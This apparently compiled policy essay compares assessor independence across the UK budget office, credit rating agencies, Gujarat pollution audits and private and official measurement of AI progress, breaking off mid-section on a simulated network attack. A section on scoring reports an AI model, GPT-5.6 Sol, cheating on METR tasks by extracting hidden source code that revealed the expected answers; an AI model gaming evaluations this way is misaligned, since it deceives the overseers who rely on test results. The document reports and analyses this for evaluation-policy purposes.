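At 11.35 am on 26 November 2025, someone opened the OBR's new forecast on its website, about an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced the tax rises it described (Coast FM, *OBR chief Richard Hughes resigns after budget leak investigation*, 2025). The web address was easy to guess because it was the March forecast's address with the month changed. According to The Spectator Australia, two mistakes in the website's settings had left the file open to the public.

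The OBR's chair, Hughes (2025), in *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP*, apologised to Parliament that day and took full responsibility. Sarah Hogg, chair of the OBR's oversight board, supervised an investigation with help from a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. The investigation's report, on 1 December, called the release the "worst failure" in the office's 15 years. PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* quotes the report's finding of "heavy damage" to the OBR's reputation. Hughes resigned, also on 1 December.

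The investigation concerned the website and did not find fault with the forecast. The case differs from McEntarfer's because Hughes left over an operational failure that his own office had admitted. But the timing was awkward, because three days earlier the OBR had sent the Treasury Committee a history of its forecasts, which opposition politicians used to accuse Reeves of exaggerating the shortfall in the public finances. She denied it. The leak was reason enough for Hughes to resign. Still, the committee's veto covers only dismissal, so it would not protect a chair whom ministers pressed to resign.

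The leak also raised the question of who should publish the forecasts. Nation.Cymru reported that the investigation suggested either moving the OBR's publications to a government web domain or letting the Treasury publish the two main forecasts each year. The Treasury may well run a safer website, but under the second option it would have controlled the release of a judgement on its own plans. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026), published in June, describes an interim arrangement that uses both the government's website and the OBR's.

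## Credit ratings and pollution audits: what changes when the assessed firm pays

Both budget offices get their funding from politicians whose plans they assess. Credit rating agencies usually have a closer tie to the firms they assess, because the borrower chooses and pays the agency that rates its debt. This arrangement, known as auditee pays, is also the norm in financial auditing and many environmental inspections.

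A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. On Standard and Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the safest grade, followed by AA, A and BBB. Anything below BBB is not "investment grade".

### How a private opinion gained legal force

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate bonds in 1909, in a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds. No regulation referred to his grades, and public information explains most of them. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning investors wanted a higher return for holding it.

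Regulators began to rely on ratings in the 1930s. The Cato Institute's *SEC's Other Problem* describes how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, let banks keep valuing bonds rated BBB or higher at their purchase price. In 1936 the Office barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade. State insurance regulators then started to link an insurer's required capital to the ratings of its bonds.

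The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, followed in 1975. Its rules require brokers to keep a financial cushion, calculated by subtracting a percentage from the value of each security they own. The SEC let brokers subtract less for bonds rated investment grade by a "nationally recognized" agency. Its staff approved agencies one at a time, by letter. According to the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), the commission created this category for that one rule, but lawmakers and regulators copied it into many others. Money market funds, for example, could buy short-term debt only if it had one of the two highest grades or was of similar quality. As of January 2003, the three recognized agencies were Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

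The agencies did the assessments and judged the results, and the government attached legal consequences to the ratings. A bank that thought a rating was wrong still had to obey the rule that relied on it. White (2010), in *Markets*, says regulators outsourced their judgement, and argues that this virtually guaranteed serious financial damage whenever the agencies made mistakes. Supervision was light. The agencies rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy in 2001. Senate staff who investigated found little that would hold the agencies accountable if they performed badly again.

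### Why issuers began to pay, and what happened to S&P's ratings

The rating agencies originally charged investors, but ratings are hard to sell to them because one subscriber can pass a rating on to others who have not paid. A bond's issuer has a stronger reason to pay, since a good rating reduces its interest costs and lets banks buy the bond. Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

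For four years, therefore, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds but took payment from different customers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. It compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bond, so that a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers would affect both ratings.

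Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise reduced the interest rate on a typical bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more to gain from a better grade.

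This is good evidence that the source of payment changed the ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that an issuer with a contract has more reason to share private information with its agency. After the switch, agencies paid by issuers improved at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Better information could explain part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found, if the agencies had most to learn about weaker borrowers. It less easily explains why ratings rose where fees were higher. Issuer payment may have given the agencies both better information and a reason to be generous.

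Charging investors also creates a conflict of interest, because investors who own a bond want a high rating and those betting against it want a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards the paying client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

### How one agency went beyond its own model

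The best-known failure of ratings paid for by issuers came with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO borrows money to buy loans, bonds or mortgage-related securities. It borrows in layers, called tranches, and losses fall on the lowest layer first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the assets underneath it. The more of those assets that might fail at the same time, the smaller the top tranche must be to deserve AAA. A rating agency uses a model to estimate how many might fail together.

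The bank arranging a CDO often could not sell it without the ratings named in the sales documents, but it had a strong bargaining position with the agencies. It had free access to their software, so it usually knew what the model would produce before it asked for a rating. If it could not agree with an agency on the assumptions, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

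Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs using data from one of the three big rating agencies, which they do not name. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that qualified for AAA under the agency's model. In their 2009 draft, the share rated AAA was larger in 84% of cases, and on average the agency added 12.1 percentage points.

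The agency added most to the AAA share where the model supported the smallest one. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 points to reach 69.4%. In the top fifth, the average share was 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with very different assets therefore ended up with AAA tranches of fairly similar size, as one would expect if the arrangers wanted a large AAA tranche whatever the deal contained.

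Griffin and Tang found that factors the model left out, including the manager's experience and the presence of insurance, did not account for the additions. The CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had been using their knowledge to correct the model, those CDOs should have held up as well as the others.

The 2009 draft also reports that only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the agency's published limit on default risk for that grade. Most met the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limit, the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average, and that the difference was worth about $86 billion across the sample.

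An honest analyst can also be too optimistic, so none of this proves that the agency was trying to please its customers. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, give more direct evidence of motive. They compared two groups within one agency that had different financial incentives, the division that rated new deals and the department that monitored them afterwards. The division rating new deals made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most from them were more likely to be downgraded later.

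Researchers disagree about how competition between agencies contributed to inflated ratings. One explanation is ratings shopping, in which issuers collect opinions from several agencies and use only the highest. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found suggestive evidence of this, since tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. It also found that an agency raised its ratings above its model's results when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. On this account, agencies lowered their standards to keep business, so even a second rating gave investors little protection. Both explanations depend on issuers being free to choose which agencies rate their securities.

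### The agencies' defence and the reforms

In October 2008, S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts and that the SEC had not found that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. He also said that virtually nobody had anticipated the collapse. Griffin and Tang accept that the SEC's examination of more than two million emails turned up only a few embarrassing ones. But an agency's judgements can become more lenient without anyone mentioning it in an email. An unexpected collapse would explain why so many ratings fell, but not why the ratings of the CDOs with the largest additions fell furthest.

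*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises the argument from reputation that the agencies' defenders had long relied on. An agency has a business only as long as investors trust its ratings, so no single fee could be worth losing that trust. The argument has some force for ordinary corporate bonds, where defaults occur regularly and investors can see which ratings were wrong. It is weaker for a new product whose failures occur together after years of profitable sales. It also assumes that dissatisfied investors can stop using the agency, but many had to use ratings from one of a few recognised firms.

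In June 2008 the SEC proposed to stop credit rating agencies from rating securities they had advised on, to keep their analysts out of fee negotiations and to restrict gifts. It adopted some of that year's proposals and sought further comment on others. New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that made issuers pay upfront, which made it harder for issuers to get several preliminary opinions and pay only for the most favorable. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The Senate had voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some new securities, but the final law required a study of the idea instead.

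So issuers kept choosing and paying the agencies that rated them. White opposed heavier regulation in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, arguing that it would make it harder for new agencies to enter the market. His objection is compatible with removing ratings from the rules, which would help new agencies compete. We can't learn from either approach what happens when the assessed firm can't choose its assessor, but a team of economists tested this with factories in India.

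### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit each year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

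Under the usual arrangement, a plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the system had sensible safeguards. Auditors had to be certified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

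Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that appeared to be subject to the audit requirement. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the existing ones.

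| | Usual arrangement | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of in advance | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, known as backchecks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers used the backchecks to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

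Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also ran backchecks at a sample of plants outside the treatment group, without telling the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both arrangements.

### Reported pollution, actual pollution and the fall in emissions

Auditors at the untreated plants reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but in the backchecks only 41% were. The false reports clustered just below the limit, where they would attract least attention. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The auditors must have been inventing many of the numbers, because if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the backchecks would have shown a similar cluster.

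Across all pollutants, the backchecks at untreated plants found 56% of readings within the limit, but the auditors reported about 85%. The auditors therefore falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued at treated plants, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

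The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting differently under the two arrangements, not from better auditors. Several firms worked for treated and untreated plants at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two groups, those at treated plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The firms evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did so more often when they had a financial incentive.

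About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at untreated ones (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their average). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty untreated plants raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

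The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants far above it, which had the most to fear from accurate reports. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution here because the regulator was already willing to act on bad results.

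### Which change did the work

The treated plants got all the changes together because there were too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would fail on their own. If auditors were paid a higher fee without backchecks, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. With backchecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient as long as plants could choose whom to hire.

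The evidence for separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the backchecks is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at treated plants at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but not at untreated plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but all the treated plants got it at the same time, so something else that changed for them that season could have caused the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at untreated plants after a recent backcheck on one of their clients, which suggests that the backchecks mattered too. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of payment from a pool.

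The test lasted only two years, and people might learn to cheat the arrangement given more time. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering colleges could eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but the cost figure omits part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Repeat checks on AI models

The experiment depended on a second reading that everyone could treat as correct. An engineer can return to the same chimney with the same equipment and measure the same pollutant. An AI capability is harder to measure again, because two honest teams may get different results if one is more skilled at elicitation. If teams earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, the first could lose it for finding something that the second missed. A backcheck on an AI evaluation would also need access to the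 same version of the model, which the company controls.

Repeat checks could still catch cruder failures. Many of the Gujarat auditors had reported measurements that nobody took, rather than misjudging a difficult case. A second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same model, with the same prompts and settings, and compare the scores. This would check whether the first team did the work it reported, but not whether the model is safe.

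Random assignment needs enough qualified assessors to choose from. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms doing fairly standard work in its first year, but an AI evaluator who specialises in biology cannot simply replace one who specialises in hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where assessors need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. A pool of assessors also needs funding, which is a problem for proposals to license AI verifiers too. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool themselves. A permanent scheme could charge the assessed firms a compulsory fee, as long as they could not use it to choose or reward their assessor.

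## Measurements and forecasts of AI progress: private sources and official reports

Private organisations produce most of the widely used measurements of AI progress, and official reports rely on them. With weather, by contrast, the government measured the rain, so outsiders could check The Weather Channel's forecasts.

The best-known measurement of AI progress is a chart by METR, a non-profit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. It plots the length of task that AI models can complete. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR gets most of its money from philanthropies. AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, so it avoids the most obvious form of "auditee pays", in which companies pay their own evaluators, but it still relies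 partly on the firms it tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a broader measurement called the Capabilities Index. A single benchmark cannot separate two weak models that both score 0%, or two strong ones that both score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method for joining many benchmarks into one scale. Two of its five authors worked at Google DeepMind. The index can be no broader than its benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

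### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first gives each task, usually in software, to skilled people and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of tasks that nobody finished.

An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. It usually succeeds less often on longer tasks. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

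The curve can be written as: odds of success = (H / t)^k. Here t is the time people need, H is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of four hours and a k of 1, the curve gives these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
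| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The same model has an 80% horizon of one hour. If a model released eight months later has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not the time a model spends working. A model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

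For real models the gap between the two horizons is often wider. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and gives no information about reliability. He is right when it comes to leaving a model to work unsupervised, but 50% may be enough for a hacker who can try again after a failure.

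### Human times and harder tasks

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real work because a computer scores them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own contacts.

That second objection affects the horizons more than the trend. If people needed twice as long for every task, every model's horizon would double, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its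 strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also change the trend. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

The logarithmic scale may also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on the chart.

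The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a new collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were the same.

By then the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, so their limits were hard to determine. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He also quotes METR researcher David Rein, who warns that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

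METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), uses much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

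### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
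| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

When a model steals the answer to a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have solved the task itself. METR's usual rule, which counts stolen answers as failures, therefore probably underestimates what Sol can do. Counting them as successes overestimates its ability to do the tasks as intended, and discarding them removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

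The private evaluator METR considered none of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

METR chose the tasks, ran them and judged the results, while OpenAI controlled access and the report needed OpenAI's approval. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

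### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. The model plays through a harness, a program that passes it the state of the game and manages what it remembers. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The run with the adapter cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

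OpenAI had been making this point since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up understated GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities by omitting the same two features. These features evidently matter a great deal, since Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning setting switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

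Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7% Astra scored on the same harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, instead compared it with the 99.9% Astra scored with an adapter. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapter score gives a better idea of what a customer, or an attacker, could get from Astra. ARC Prize chose the games, ran the tests, judged the results and published both scores, so readers could see how much the set-up mattered.

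### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned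 them.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI had paid for the questions, run the test and published the result, while the public thought FrontierMath was independent of OpenAI. The mathematicians, who were the most likely to object, learned who was paying after they had done the work.

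Epoch now discloses OpenAI's ownership and access, and it keeps the solutions to about 50 problems private. A company that had trained on the other solutions would probably do worse on these problems, which gives Epoch a way to detect such training. Epoch also runs its own tests. In April 2025, it found that the released version of o3 scored about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap does not prove that it misreported anything.

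### What official reports measure and what they borrow

The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered two years of work on hacking, biology, chemistry, software and the safeguards that companies put on their models. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. For this estimate, it borrowed METR's idea of measuring tasks by how long they take humans, but used its own results. It chose and ran the tasks, judged the answers and published the trend, though it needed the companies' permission to test models before release.

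The International AI Safety Report summarises other people's evidence, including METR's time horizons, and does no testing of its own. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. About 30 governments have nominated advisers, and the British institute provides the secretariat. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by the report's writers in Transformer, explains that they now publish updates between the annual editions. Their evidence on weapons includes decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to release models with extra safeguards. The companies had not shown that the models were dangerous but could not rule it out.

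A review has to use the available evidence, and expert reviewers can remove weak claims. But a company's finding can look more independent than it is once it appears in a report that 30 governments support. A newspaper and an official report that both cite METR's chart are citing the same measurement.

### The companies' figures on AI doing their research

Companies also report how much AI speeds up their own research, which outsiders have almost no way to check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46%, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring a training run but only 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models.

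These numbers are well below what METR's chart might suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's benchmark greatly overestimate the length of task AI can manage in real research. Part of the gap may arise because METR mostly times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's staff know their own systems. METR once found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in its own code. A working week is about 13 times as long as a three-hour task, so the difference in familiarity alone could account for the gap.

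Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code as before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The Decoder reports that in a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had raised their output fourfold, though Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast, which is one meaning of the claim. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited the figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

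In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR criticised the staff survey for its small sample and wording. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to 2.

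After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

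### The record of AI forecasts so far

Forecasters disagree widely about AI, and many of their predictions concern dates that have not arrived. A few have come due:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Two companies' models reached gold level in July 2025 |
| Subject experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | The same |
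| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | More than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, over a year later |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | An 80% time horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About 66 minutes for GPT-5.2, released that December |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | AI would speed up research 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR's estimate of about 2 times at Anthropic |

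The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records, mostly on politics and economics. Their Brier score on this question was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible. One question is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks in the same tournament. A good record of forecasting politics and economics evidently does not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI.

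Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, erred in the other direction by expecting progress to be faster than it was. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, which makes his forecast hard to score. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter read the four-hour figure off one of the project's graphs, and another noted that a coding score was about 75% in a month when 85% was needed to match the scenario. The project later graded its measurable predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as it expected.

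Yet the scenario may have underestimated how quickly research would speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says METR's estimate for Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also says Greenblatt's forecast proved too low. But if the true speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused about 80% of it, as METR guesses, then AI made research about 1.24 times as fast and Greenblatt was right. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

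Long-range forecasts are hard to compare because they predict different things. OpenAI's target for its own product is an AI researcher by March 2028. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, collects predictions of when the first "general AI" will appear, and its definition requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car. Someone could expect OpenAI to meet its target and still give Metaculus a much later date, because software alone cannot build the car.

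### What a public forecasting office could add

Britain's budget office has a legal right to the government information it reasonably needs. A public forecasting office for AI with a similar right to companies' information could use the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic had put its own acceleration at 1.7 times in a published document, while METR arrived at 1.9, largely because it included unreleased models. OpenAI already argues that the law should require AI companies to track and report how much AI is speeding up their research.

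Such an office would have to keep many of its reasons secret, as METR did. The public could still judge it by how often its dated forecasts came true, even without seeing the evidence behind them.

The office would probably not be much more accurate than the best private forecasters. CBO has better access to government data than private forecasters do, but its forecasts are only as accurate as their average. A government that was counting on AI investment, or wanted a reason not to regulate, might press the office for convenient forecasts, so the director would need protection from dismissal. A separate body should measure AI progress, because an office that controlled the tests could make its own forecasts look more accurate.

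The government could instead pay for the measurements and leave the forecasting to others, as it does for much commercial weather forecasting. Timing skilled people is expensive when each task lasts a week. Having three people do each of 100 such tasks would take 12,000 hours, which costs $1.2 million at $100 an hour. That is a lot for a 30-person non-profit but little for a government, and every forecaster could use the results.

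## The United Kingdom: a public evaluator with voluntary access

The British government funds a good deal of AI measurement through its AI Security Institute, which tests models from the leading AI companies before public release. No law requires the companies to take part.

### How the institute got access without a law

The institute opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when the government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Leading AI companies agreed there that governments should test new models before release, but this political promise was not legally binding. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that ministers set up the institute without legislation. It could therefore start work quickly, but it lacks the legal right to information that Britain's budget office has.

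The government committed £100 million to this work in 2023. By 2025 the institute had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, which made it much larger than the US government's testing centre.

Companies have some reasons to cooperate with the AI Security Institute. In an early account of its work, the institute said it could give them feedback on weaknesses in their safeguards and draw on national security expertise that other evaluators lack. In its first year, the institute ran several pre-deployment tests and published results for four models from major companies. Its access still depends on voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

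On 14 February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The effects of AI on society had been one of its four priorities, but Rost writes that its new, narrower remit left out bias, discrimination and broader social harms. The institute has continued to study how AI affects ordinary users, and in June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask. Because no statute defines the institute's job, ministers can change what it studies without a vote in Parliament.

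### The simulated network attack

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the AI Security Institute reported how well the new Anthropic model could attack a computer network. The main test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, works on its own, and can use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

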